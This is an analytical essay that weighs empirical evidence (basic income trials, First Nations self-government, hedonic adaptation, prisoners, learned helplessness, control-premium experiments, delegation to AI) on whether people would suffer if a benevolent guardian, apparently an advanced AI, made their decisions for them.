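Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, so the random selection no longer guarantees that the two sets of respondents were alike. Suppose that 20% of recipients would have answered anyway, and were exactly as satisfied as the control group (6.8). The other 11% answered only because they had received the basic income, perhaps out of gratitude. To bring the recipients' average up to 7.3, they would have had to average about 8.2. That's high for unemployed people but not impossible, so differences in who responded could explain the whole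 gap in satisfaction.

Hämäläinen and colleagues (2025) estimated that the basic income may have reduced purchases of psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants, by 8% to 11%. This evidence doesn't depend on who answered a phone survey, and it suggests that at least some of the gain was real. People might buy fewer drugs for reasons other than feeling better, but they probably wouldn't do so out of gratitude to the experimenters.

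Even if the gain was real, fewer conditions may explain only part of it. Recipients kept the €560 when they found work, which made them better off than members of the control group who found similar jobs. They also knew the payment would arrive every month for two years, so part of the gain may have come from security, which a guardian could easily offer.

Conditions for other unemployed people also became stricter in 2018, when the government introduced the "activation model", which cut benefits for those who did too little work, training or job-seeking. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (2020) says that this complicates the employment results. It also complicates the satisfaction results, because the survey took place late in the experiment. Part of the difference in satisfaction may arise because the control group felt more harassed than usual, just as residents on the comparison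 floor in the Connecticut care home may have felt worse than usual.

### A people's collective say

A people can lose authority over its shared affairs even if its members still choose their own jobs and spouses. Canada's First Nations, who make up most of the country's indigenous population, lost much of that authority under the Indian Act of 1876. Federal officials controlled reserve land and money, could overrule local councils, and for generations sent children to residential schools, where many suffered abuse. In return, the government provided schooling, health care and housing, often of poor quality.

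In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared suicides among young people from 1987 to 1992 across nearly 200 communities in British Columbia. They recorded whether each community had won a large measure of self-government, had pursued claims to its land, had some control over schools, health services, and police and fire services, and had facilities for cultural events.

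The youth suicide rate in self-governing communities was about 18 a year per 100,000 young people, compared with 121 elsewhere. Communities with none of the six markers had a rate of about 138, and those with all six had no youth suicides.

In such small communities, having no suicides is weaker evidence than it seems. If a community has 90 young people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of suicide every year, the expected number of suicides over five years is 0.45, and about 64% of such communities would have none by chance. The difference between the rates of 18 and 121 is harder to attribute to chance, but only a small minority of communities were self-governing, so a few more deaths there would have changed their rate considerably.

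Chandler and Lalonde later found the same pattern in deaths from 1993 to 2000. With Darcy Hallett (2007), they found far fewer youth suicides in communities where at least half the people could converse in their indigenous language. These results are encouraging, but they come from the same research team and province.

Causation could also run in the opposite direction. A community coping with repeated suicides may have little of the energy and trust needed to negotiate with two governments for years. Critics add that most of the six markers measure local control rather than cultural continuity. That is a problem for Chandler and Lalonde's theory, but it makes the study more relevant to outside rule.

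Poverty is a more serious difficulty. In a Statistics Canada study of First Nations people across the country, Kumar and Tjepkema (2019) found that differences in income, employment, education, marital status and place of residence accounted for 78% of their excess suicide risk compared with non-indigenous Canadians. Self-government can therefore explain less of that risk, although outside rule probably caused some of the poverty. A guardian who met everyone's material needs would remove the poverty but not the outside rule, and we can't tell from these communities how people would fare then.

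The usual survey questions would not capture much of this. A young woman on a reserve might tell an interviewer that she is free to decide how to live, because nobody stops her from moving to Vancouver, yet have no say over whether the local school teaches her grandmother's language. Suicide rates, by contrast, reflect the despair of perhaps one young person in a thousand, so two communities with very different rates could have the same average life satisfaction.

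### How well each case isolates authority

The Finnish experiment gives the best evidence for separating the effect of losing authority from the effect of poor treatment. A lottery decided who was freed from the conditions attached to benefits, both groups received similar sums, and neither suffered the kind of abuse or neglect found in bad institutions. Legal guardianship gives the next best evidence, because people with and without guardians often use the same services, and differences between states make it partly arbitrary who gets a guardian. The main difficulty is that people with guardians tend to be more disabled, but researchers with good records could largely adjust for this.

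The evidence from moves out of institutions comes third. It compares the same people before and after they moved, but they began to receive better treatment on the same day they gained more choice. The evidence from First Nations communities comes last because outside rule also brought dispossession, poverty and residential schools, and no community experienced outside rule without these harms.

Ranking these cases by how much authority was at stake almost reverses the order. The Finns escaped a benefit office's demands, but they could already vote, move house and marry as they pleased. Even a real gain of half a point wouldn't show what they would lose under a guardian that could overrule them on everything. Only the First Nations lost their say as a whole people, as everyone would under such a guardian.

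## Whether people get used to losing control

Defenders of guardianship could accept that people become less satisfied when somebody takes over their decisions, and still expect that dissatisfaction to fade with time. A guardian might rule for a lifetime, whereas Finland's basic income experiment lasted two years, and Rodin and Langer went back to the Connecticut care home after 18 months.

Set-point theory supports the view that people get used to losing control. It holds that everyone has a usual level of happiness, which good and bad events disturb only for a while. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared this to a treadmill in 1971, according to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018). People judge each event against what they are used to, so an improvement soon feels ordinary and they need another one to feel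 pleased again. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from data on twins that the stable part of a person's happiness is 80% heritable, and concluded that circumstances hardly matter.

The twin studies don't show that people would get used to living under a guardian. Heritability is the share of the differences within a particular group that genes explain, and it is higher when everyone in the group lives in similar conditions. None of the twins lived under a guardian. If half of them had, and it had made them miserable, the same genes would have explained a smaller share of the differences in life satisfaction.

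The most famous evidence for the theory is a small 1978 study in which Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 other people. The winners were not significantly happier than these others. The accident victims were less happy by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large difference, but they were still above the middle of the scale, which many readers took as a sign that people adapt to almost anything. Nobody had measured the winners' or the accident victims' happiness beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether they had returned to their earlier level.

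### How researchers measure adaptation

A proper test follows the same people for years before and after an event. In simple form, the equation is

*satisfaction this year = the person's usual level + effect of the time since the event + everything else*

This is the kind of fixed-effects model that Kesavayuth and colleagues used to study perceived control, with each person's usual level as the baseline. Suppose that a woman who usually rates her life at 7.5 comes under guardianship. These numbers are invented:

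| Year under guardianship | Her rating | Difference from her usual level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5 | −2.0 |
| Second | 6.1 | −1.4 |
| Third | 6.6 | −0.9 |
| Sixth | 7.1 | −0.4 |

By the sixth year, she has recovered 1.6 of the 2.0 points she lost, so she has adapted by 80%. If she had not adapted at all, the last column would show −2.0 in every row.

The result depends on which years are used as the baseline. If she spent the year before the court's decision fighting the case, and rated her life at 7.1 that year, a researcher who used only that year would conclude that she had adapted completely. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008), which analysed twenty years of interviews with Germans, found such an early drop among men, whose satisfaction was already lower up to four years before they became unemployed.

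### Which events people get used to

Clark and colleagues studied six events and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to five of them: marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Widowhood caused the largest initial fall, but most of it had gone after two years. Failing to reject complete adaptation doesn't prove it, though, especially for widowers, of whom there were only 123.

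Unemployment was the exception. The table shows how much less satisfied people were when they were unemployed than when they were neither working nor looking for work, with income and health held constant.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
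| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

Men with jobs were another 0.23 points more satisfied, so a man who went from work to unemployment lost about a full point. After five years, the plausible range for men was −0.90 to −0.14, which rules out complete adaptation. For women, it was −0.68 to 0.39, so they may have adapted completely or not at all. The later figures also come only from people who were still unemployed, so they would overstate adaptation if those who minded most found work sooner. People could not leave a guardian's rule the way unemployed people can leave unemployment by finding work.

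Other research agrees that unemployment is hard to get used to. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that people's satisfaction generally falls further with each new spell of unemployment. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025), in *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, analysed 41,402 events in the lives of 40,121 Germans. Because events often come together, as when a divorce follows a job loss, they allowed for the effects of other events. Unemployment still lowered satisfaction, and the estimate hardly depended on how they made this adjustment.

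Severe disability also seems to have lasting effects. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* cites research by Diener and others in which people had not fully adapted to it after many years. Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, followed Australians for up to four years after an event and found no adaptation to serious injury or illness, separation from a partner or major financial loss. The result for separation seems to contradict the German finding on divorce. One likely reason is that the legal divorce often comes long after the couple has parted, when the worst of the distress has passed.

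Disabled people often depend on others for things they used to do themselves, so their experience is relevant to guardianship. But disability can also bring pain and lost income, which a benevolent guardian would not cause, and these studies can't separate their effects from the effect of depending on others.

Being fired had little effect of its own in the Australian data, and being laid off had only a brief one in Germany. Many people who lose a job soon find another, and the lasting harm comes from staying unemployed. A guardian's rule would also be a lasting condition, but so is widowhood, and most people seem to get used to that. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and concluded that an event's effects don't simply depend on how desirable it is supposed to be. So even if everyone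 agreed that losing control is bad, we could not infer how long they would suffer from it.

People would also adapt to the good things a guardian gave them. In the Australian data, people's mood improved after every kind of positive event, but the improvement disappeared within two years. Financial gains and retirement did have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. If the same happened under a guardian, wealth would leave people more satisfied with their lives but not much more cheerful from day to day.

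People vary widely around the average. Luhmann and Intelisano report that about a fifth of the people in long-running panels have a significant and lasting rise or fall in life satisfaction. They also cite evidence that an external locus of control (the belief that outside forces such as fate run one's life) protects people after a spouse's death, though other studies found that a sense of control protects people after difficult events. People with an external locus of control might therefore get used to a guardian more easily, but the evidence is too mixed to be sure.

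### Lost control, lost income or lost standing

An unemployed person loses income, a daily routine and some control over the future, and also fails to do what others expect of an adult. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, separated these losses by studying long-term unemployed people who retire. After retiring, these people still have no job and their days hardly change, but nobody expects them to work any more.

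The researchers followed 696 Germans who retired after long-term unemployment. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5, while their household income, adjusted for household size, rose by only 6%. Among people who retired from a job, satisfaction stayed at 7.2. After adjusting for changes in health, income and family life, men who retired from unemployment and had no earlier spells of it gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. For women with the same history, the difference was only 0.03, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life did gain.

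In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, Hetschko and colleagues attribute most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to the loss of identity that comes from violating the social norm that people of working age should have a job. They cite British research that fits this explanation, in which the happiness gap between unemployed and employed people is smaller where unemployment is high. They also cite a study in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people did, but were much less satisfied with their lives. So unemployed people seem to get used to daily life without work, but not to the loss of identity.

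Another possible explanation is that retirement frees people from the employment office's demands, as the Finnish experiment did. But from 1986 to 2008, Germans aged 58 or older could draw unemployment benefits without having to accept job offers. The unemployed people in the study were almost 60 on average at their last interview before retiring, so many of them may already have been free of those demands.

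The rules also forced many of them to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain was even larger when retirement was forced. It should have been smaller if losing the right to decide were harmful in itself. But these people lost only the right to stay unemployed, which few would want to keep.

The result is less clear for the 258 people whom the researchers could follow from work through unemployment to retirement. Their average satisfaction was 6.31 in their last year of work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 once retired. The rise on retirement was much larger than the fall it was supposed to reverse. They may already have been worried about their jobs in that last year, as the German men in the other study seem to have been. But with that year as the baseline, the raw averages alone are weak evidence that unemployment hurt them.

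If the harm comes mostly from lost standing, the outlook under a guardian is fairly good. Everyone would lose control at once, so nobody would lose standing relative to their neighbours, and children might grow up without expecting adults to run their own affairs. But people might keep for a long time the old norm that an adult provides for his family and makes his own decisions. Men who had learned it could feel like failures even if every other man on the street was in the same position.

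Hetschko and colleagues also suggest that hope prevents the unemployed from adapting. A widow knows that her husband won't come back, but an unemployed man can still find a job, so he goes on judging his life by whether he has one. If they are right, people who had no chance of removing a guardian would get used to it sooner. But people don't fully adapt to severe disability either, even though it is often permanent, which suggests that hope isn't the full explanation.

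### Prisoners

Prisoners lose control over almost everything at once, including when they eat, whom they live with and when they can go outside. In Canada, the psychologists Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino found that inmates were most distressed at the start of their sentences and became less depressed and anxious over the next year or so. Zamble then followed 25 long-term prisoners for more than seven years and found no sign of general deterioration (*Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates*, 1992). The prisoners spent more time working than on any other activity.

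This shows that people can live for years with very little control without breaking down mentally, but it doesn't show that they return to their earlier level of satisfaction. The men were first interviewed in prison, possibly at one of the worst moments of their lives, so they could have improved and still been well below their usual level. Zamble's sample was also very small. In an older thesis on first offenders, Steininger found that depression and anxiety eased in the middle of the first year but returned to their initial level by the end of it. Jones and Cummins note that some research has suggested imprisonment does not harm psychological wellbeing, but that the findings are too inconsistent to be conclusive.

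Like a prison, a guardian would have the final say over people's lives and be impossible to leave. Prison is otherwise much worse, because prisoners are separated from their families, often live in danger and carry the stigma of a conviction. If people can adapt to that, they could presumably adapt to a comfortable life in which someone else makes the decisions. But most prisoners, unlike people under a guardian, have a release date to look forward to and may accept that they deserve their punishment.

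Prisoners also seem to cope differently as time passes. *Effect of time in prison on prisoners’ use of coping strategies* reports that shorter-term prisoners more often tried to solve their problems, while longer-term prisoners relied more on managing their feelings. The study compared different people, so it doesn't prove that prison changed how they coped. But managing one's feelings is a sensible response to problems one can't solve, and it may explain why distress declines even though the prison stays the same.

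### Why ratings recover

A woman whose rating returns to 7.5 under a guardian may have found new things to enjoy. With no bills to pay or forms to fill in, she might take up the cello and see more of her friends. If so, her life has really improved, and defenders of guardianship can fairly count that in its favour.

She may also have lowered her aims. In a formula that Luhmann and Intelisano take from the psychologists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, how good a situation feels depends on two things:

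*feeling = c + f(situation − what the person is used to)*

The constant *c* is how good or bad the situation is, regardless of what the person has known before. The function *f* is the effect of the contrast with what she is used to, and it is zero when there is no contrast. Suppose a person's control over her life drops from 8 to 4 on some scale, and each year the level she is used to moves halfway towards 4. The contrast is −4 in the first year, −2 in the second and −1 in the third. The contrast soon nearly disappears, but *c* remains. The low expectations that may make Cambodians satisfied with their freedom would change the contrast, not *c*.

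People may also change how they use the scale. A man might rate his life at 7 before an accident, 5 just after it and 7 again five years later. A panel study would record complete adaptation. But if he now says that his old life deserved a 9, he is still two points worse off by his present standards. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that panel studies may overstate adaptation for this reason. It used plots of how people's satisfaction had changed over ten years. Of the 1,127 people whose satisfaction had moved by more than a point in total, at most 147 (13%) had returned to roughly where they started.

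That figure is lower than set-point theory would suggest, but it doesn't directly measure failure to adapt. Many of the others may have had lasting improvements, such as a good marriage or a better job, with nothing to recover from. A plot covering ten years also depends on memory, and people who like to see their lives as progress may remember the early years as worse than they were.

### Learned helplessness

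Finally, people may stop complaining because they have stopped trying. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and Bruce Overmier studied this in dogs. One group received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was "yoked" to one in the first, so it received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. Later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most dogs in the first and third groups quickly learned to jump, but most of the yoked dogs lay down and waited for the shock to end.

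Yoking separates control from treatment, which almost none of the research on guardianship or institutions can do. Both groups suffered the same amount of pain, so only the lack of control could explain the difference. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes a human version that used an unpleasant noise. People whose button had not stopped the noise later did not try to end it, even when they could have.

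The researchers called this learned helplessness, because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation in 2016, concluding that passivity is the default and that animals have to learn that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier explain in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023) that prolonged pain or stress activates cells in the brainstem that make an animal passive and fearful, whether or not it has learned anything about control. If the animal detects that it can control the shock, circuits in the front of the brain suppress this reaction.

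*Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* takes this to mean that people expect by default to have no control. That goes further than the experiments, which are about how animals react to pain and stress and don't show that a lack of control harms an animal that is warm, fed and safe. A guardian that prevented most suffering would remove the trigger for helplessness, so the experiments are weaker evidence against guardianship than they appear.

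But even a very capable guardian might be unable to prevent grief, rejection or jealousy. Rats that have controlled a shock cope better with later shocks they can't control. If people are similar, those who had never had much control might be more easily overwhelmed when something went wrong, especially if the guardian failed.

Helplessness also makes it harder to tell whether people object. The yoked dogs did not look content, and helpless people would probably report low life satisfaction. But those people might not protest, vote against the guardian or ask to make their own decisions again. An observer who looked only for resistance would conclude that they had accepted the arrangement, even though a life satisfaction survey could detect their misery.

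### People born under a guardian

After a few generations, nobody under a guardian would remember anything else. Panel studies can't show how satisfied such people would be, because they measure adaptation by comparing each person's satisfaction with its earlier level. When Clark and colleagues estimated adaptation to unemployment, they had to leave out anyone who was already unemployed at the first interview, because they had no record of that person's satisfaction beforehand.

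The problem is permanent for someone born under a guardian. If guardianship lowered her satisfaction by a point throughout her life, the equation would treat that point as part of her usual level. A woman who would have rated her life at 8 in a free society but rates it at 7 under a guardian would look the same as a woman whose natural level is 7. More interviews wouldn't help, because she would be under guardianship at every one.

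In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, the two sides disagree about *c*. Someone who has never had control would feel no contrast with her own past, so her satisfaction would depend on *c*. Defenders of guardianship expect *c* to be close to zero when a person is well looked after. Those who believe in a universal need for autonomy expect it to be negative if the guardian frustrates that need, even for people who have never had control.

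The lasting effects of unemployment and disability may not come from a negative *c*, even though the contrast with the past should have faded after several years. Unemployed and disabled people can still compare themselves with people around them who have jobs or good health, and many still hope to recover what they lost. People born under a universal guardian would see nobody who ran their own life. Adults who had grown up under communism come a little closer to this situation, but they could hear about life in the West, and few surveys asked how satisfied they were before the system began to collapse.

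## What people give up to keep decisions in their own hands

To find out whether people object to losing decisions, researchers have to ask them or watch what they do when keeping a decision means giving something up. Life satisfaction ratings don't measure this.

Observing how much people value control for its own sake is hard, because they usually have practical reasons to keep decisions too. Someone who won't let a broker manage her savings may expect him to choose bad investments, and she might happily hand over the money if she knew he would do better. A wise guardian would remove reasons of that kind. Economists use the term "intrinsic value" for what a decision right is worth to people apart from its results. The money people give up for that value is the control premium.

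### Putting a price on a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a game to isolate this value. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, and the two players may prefer different ones. That player also chooses the project's chance of success and pays more for a higher chance. The principal names the lowest chance of success at which she would hand over the project, and the agent gets it only if he has committed to at least that chance.

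Suppose she names 70%. If the agent offers exactly 70%, she doesn't care which of them runs the project. Either way she faces a gamble, one shaped by her own choices and the other by his. Later, the researchers show her the same two gambles without mentioning projects or agents, and find out what sure sum she considers as good as each. Say that she answers £12 for her own gamble and £14 for the agent's. She treated the two as equal when her own came with the right to decide, so

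*£12 + value of deciding = £14*

and deciding was worth £2 to her.

The sums in this example are invented, but the ratio between them is the experiment's average, with participants valuing the agent's gamble 16.7% more than their own. Most participants put a positive value on making the decision themselves, and the result held in ten versions of the game with different payoffs.

Overconfidence can't easily explain why people gave something up to keep the decision. Success depended on a number that players bought, so nobody could overrate their own skill. The principal's expectations about the agent's effort didn't matter either, because she set the condition for delegating herself.

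The value people placed on deciding also rose with the stakes, and it was higher when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The second finding counts against the idea that people keep decisions because they distrust the other party's aims. People might therefore resist even a benevolent guardian who shared their aims. However, such a guardian would also care about them, whereas the other player may only have stood to profit from the same project.

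### Bets on oneself and refusals of good advice

In another experiment, reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Overconfidence could lead people to bet on themselves, so the researchers separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

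In a 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 108 participants, largely students at the University of Delaware, could win $20. Those who had their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves in 59.9% of decisions, when their beliefs justified 56.3%. A separate group of 22 saw only the questions and bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, the same share as in the published article. So the tendency to bet on oneself more often than beliefs justify seems to weaken when people can see what it costs them.

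People also varied widely in how much they valued control. By the researchers' stricter calculation, 45 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule placed no value on it, 18 were willing to give up about $3 in expected winnings to keep it, and six paid to avoid it. An average can make the strong preference of about a quarter of these participants look like a mild preference that everyone shares.

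In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) report the experiment closest to life with a superior adviser. They analysed data from 50 people, recruited through University College London, who tried to pick the winning shape from a pair. In one block a right choice earned £10, and in another a wrong choice lost £10. The winning shapes were random, so participants were right half the time. After practising, they could pass each choice to a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee were shown on screen.

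An algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £1 would bring in £8 on average by the researchers' formula (90% of £10, minus £1), compared with £5 for guessing. The average participant would still have turned it down. In the block with gains, people were evenly split between delegating and guessing only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, which makes the control premium £3.15. (Participants paid the fee only if the algorithm was right, so it was slightly better than the formula implies.)

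Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, but they were right only 50% of the time. Correcting for this overconfidence lowered the premium they paid for control to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. They kept nearly half of the choices they should have handed over, but handed over only about 5% of those they should have kept. They also estimated fairly accurately how often they had delegated well, which the researchers take as a sign that participants knew they were losing money.

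The researchers didn't check whether participants believed the success rates on the screen. Someone who thought a 90% algorithm was right only 70% of the time would value delegating at £6, and would think refusing cost them £1 rather than £3. Delegating also meant watching a screen for two seconds while the algorithm chose, so some participants may have guessed because it was less dull.

The real sacrifices were tiny, too. Participants received the average result of ten trials drawn from 120, so giving up £3 on one trial reduced their expected pay by 2.5 pence. Over the whole session, keeping too many decisions cost them about 70 pence, which many people would pay to avoid boredom. Bartling and colleagues found that the value of deciding grows with the stakes, which makes the premium less likely to vanish for larger sums, but they also used laboratory payments.

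### What people are paying for

People who pay to keep a decision might want power, freedom from interference, or self-reliance, meaning results that depend on their own efforts. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate these motives in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, which counts against the idea that only individualistic Westerners do. Self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country.

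If that is right, people would mind a guardian more because it left them little to do that affected their own lives than because someone else had power over them. A guardian could partly deal with this by leaving people projects that could really fail. That would not satisfy republican philosophers, who object to anyone holding unchecked power over another person, but most of the participants apparently didn't share that objection.

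Other experiments suggest different explanations. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoffs, which looks more like a dislike of interference. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a third explanation, from an experiment by Fehr and others, that people hate being overruled and know that an agent may ignore their wishes. A guardian with the final say would sometimes have to overrule people.

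### Decisions people would rather not make

Making a decision can also be painful. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases. Several American parents blamed themselves, and one said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". The French parents never mentioned guilt and mostly seemed less distressed. *Autonomy Gone Awry* (Orfali and Gordon), the larger study that supplied the interviews, also found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with the loss.

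The hospitals differed in other ways. American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, French doctors gave less information about alternatives, and the two countries may differ in how much people trust doctors. Nineteen interviews can't separate these influences from the burden of deciding.

Botti and her colleagues therefore ran experiments that asked Cornell University students to imagine being the parents of a dying premature baby, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the story. The first experiment had 177 students. In one version the parents decided whether to withdraw treatment, and in the other the doctors decided to withdraw it. The table leaves out students who chose to continue treatment. Answers run from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely).

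| Average answer | Parents decide | Doctors decide and explain the alternative | Doctors decide without mentioning the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather it were the other way round | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students who made the decision themselves felt worse than those whose doctors decided and explained the alternative, and they hated deciding. Yet they were the least willing to change places. Their answers separate the two senses of minding almost perfectly, since they would have felt better without the decision but wanted to keep it. Students whose doctors decided felt some relief but had a stronger wish to switch. That wish was near the middle of the scale in this experiment and stronger in two later ones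 (5.94 and 6.78, compared with 3.18 and 3.75 among those who decided).

The relief disappeared when the doctors did not mention the alternative, so a guardian that hid options to spare people's feelings might not succeed. In the third experiment, some of the doctors added that, in their opinion, nothing could be done except withdraw treatment. Students who heard this and then had to decide felt no worse than students whose doctors decided, presumably because they felt less responsible. Clear advice can therefore make a decision much less distressing while still leaving it to the person.

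These were students imagining a tragedy, and few of the decisions a guardian would take over are tragic. Ordinary choices can also become a burden when there are too many options, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper let shoppers taste jam at a stall. About 30% of those who stopped bought a jar when the stall displayed six jams, but only 3% did when it displayed 24. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of about zero. Alexander Chernev and colleagues replied in 2015 that overload does occur when, for example, options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Even then, it may be enough to offer people fewer options and still let them choose.

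People do sometimes give decisions away. Botti and her colleagues cite a 1995 study by Kahn and Baron in which participants were willing to leave hypothetical treatment choices to doctors. They suggest that this result differs from theirs because handing a choice to a doctor is itself a decision, whereas their students had no say in who decided. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* includes both a possible drawback and a possible benefit in its model of delegation, since people who hand over a decision lose control but also escape responsibility.

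The evidence in *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* is more favourable to guardianship. People who were bad at making decisions gave up their freedom of choice, even to coercive leaders, in return for economic security. Everybody is bad at making decisions compared with a superintelligence, so many people might accept a similar bargain if they recognised how much better its decisions were.

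### Handing decisions to AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI was more accurate were much more likely to let it decide. But when participants saw evidence of its accuracy, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have. People might therefore take some time to trust a guardian with an excellent record, and some who seem to refuse it out of a love of control may just be slow to learn how accurate it is.

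Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave 243 people access to an AI that bargains better than humans in a particular trading game. Participants played in groups of three, exchanging coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game the AI suggested offers, in another it commented on offers players had drafted, and in a third it could act for them. Players could ignore the AI on any turn and make their own move.

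Of the participants, 44% liked the adviser best, and only 19% preferred the AI that acted for them. Yet groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the AI that acted. In the other games, people changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and so lost much of the benefit.

The players had less reason to delegate to the AI than the group results imply, although their reluctance looks like a control premium. Delegating raised the earnings of players who weren't using the AI by 21.6%, but the evidence that delegators themselves gained was only suggestive. Players may also not have realised how good the AI was. The experiment shows that superior ability isn't enough to make people hand over control, but it doesn't measure how much they would knowingly give up to keep it.

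Surveys cover more of life, but they rely on what people say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 Americans who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that ranged from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Participants were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional matters. They wanted less automation where they expected it to make an activity less fulfilling, which is a reason to refuse even a flawless system. When answering in their own words, many were happy for AI to do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

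That is nearly the opposite of guardianship, in which people might do a great deal for themselves but the guardian would have the final say. The sample wasn't representative, and people who already use AI are probably more comfortable with it than others. But the results fit a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in its use in their own lives. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study by Shao and others of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

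People who want more control over AI today might still accept being governed by a wise AI. They may be thinking of chatbots that make mistakes or companies that collect their data. A person can also reject an AI doctor but welcome an AI tax office, so answers about personal tasks are a poor guide to how people would vote on an AI government.

### Help that people can take back

In these experiments, people gave away one decision at a time. The Londoners who let an algorithm choose a shape could choose the next one themselves, and the traders could dismiss the AI on any turn. Under a permanent guardian, people would also give away the decision about whether to keep the guardian.

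Someone who placed no intrinsic value on deciding would still have reason to want the right to dismiss a guardian. Suppose a guardian has a 95% chance of raising a person's life satisfaction by one point a year for 40 years, and a 5% chance of lowering it by four points a year over the same period. If she can't dismiss the guardian, her expected total gain is 30 points (38 minus 8). If she can dismiss a bad one after a year, it is 37.8 points, so the right to dismiss it is worth 7.8 points for its effect on results alone. If the guardian were certain to be good, the right would have no effect on results, and only its intrinsic value would be left.

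People might therefore refuse permanent guardianship out of ordinary caution. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to convince them that the guardian was certain to be good, which would be hard. The experiments on single decisions avoid this problem, but because each covers only one decision, they can't show how much more people would demand for giving up all their later decisions too.

*Don't patronize me!* reports that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found people unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could influence the result slightly. If people feel the same about larger matters, a guardian that let them adjust its plans slightly might win much more consent than one that let them adjust nothing. But they might not stay content for decades once they noticed how little they could change.

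What people say in advance is also an unreliable guide. Families who dreaded their disabled relatives' moves out of institutions mostly approved afterwards. One extra sentence from the doctors changed how Botti's students felt about having their baby's treatment decided for them, and the Delaware students bet on themselves less often when they could see the odds. If such small changes matter for a quiz or an imagined hospital, the result of a vote on guardianship could depend heavily on the wording of the question. People also differ greatly in how much they would give up for control, so even if a clear majority voted in favour, those who would give up a lot to keep their decisions would lose them along with everyone else.
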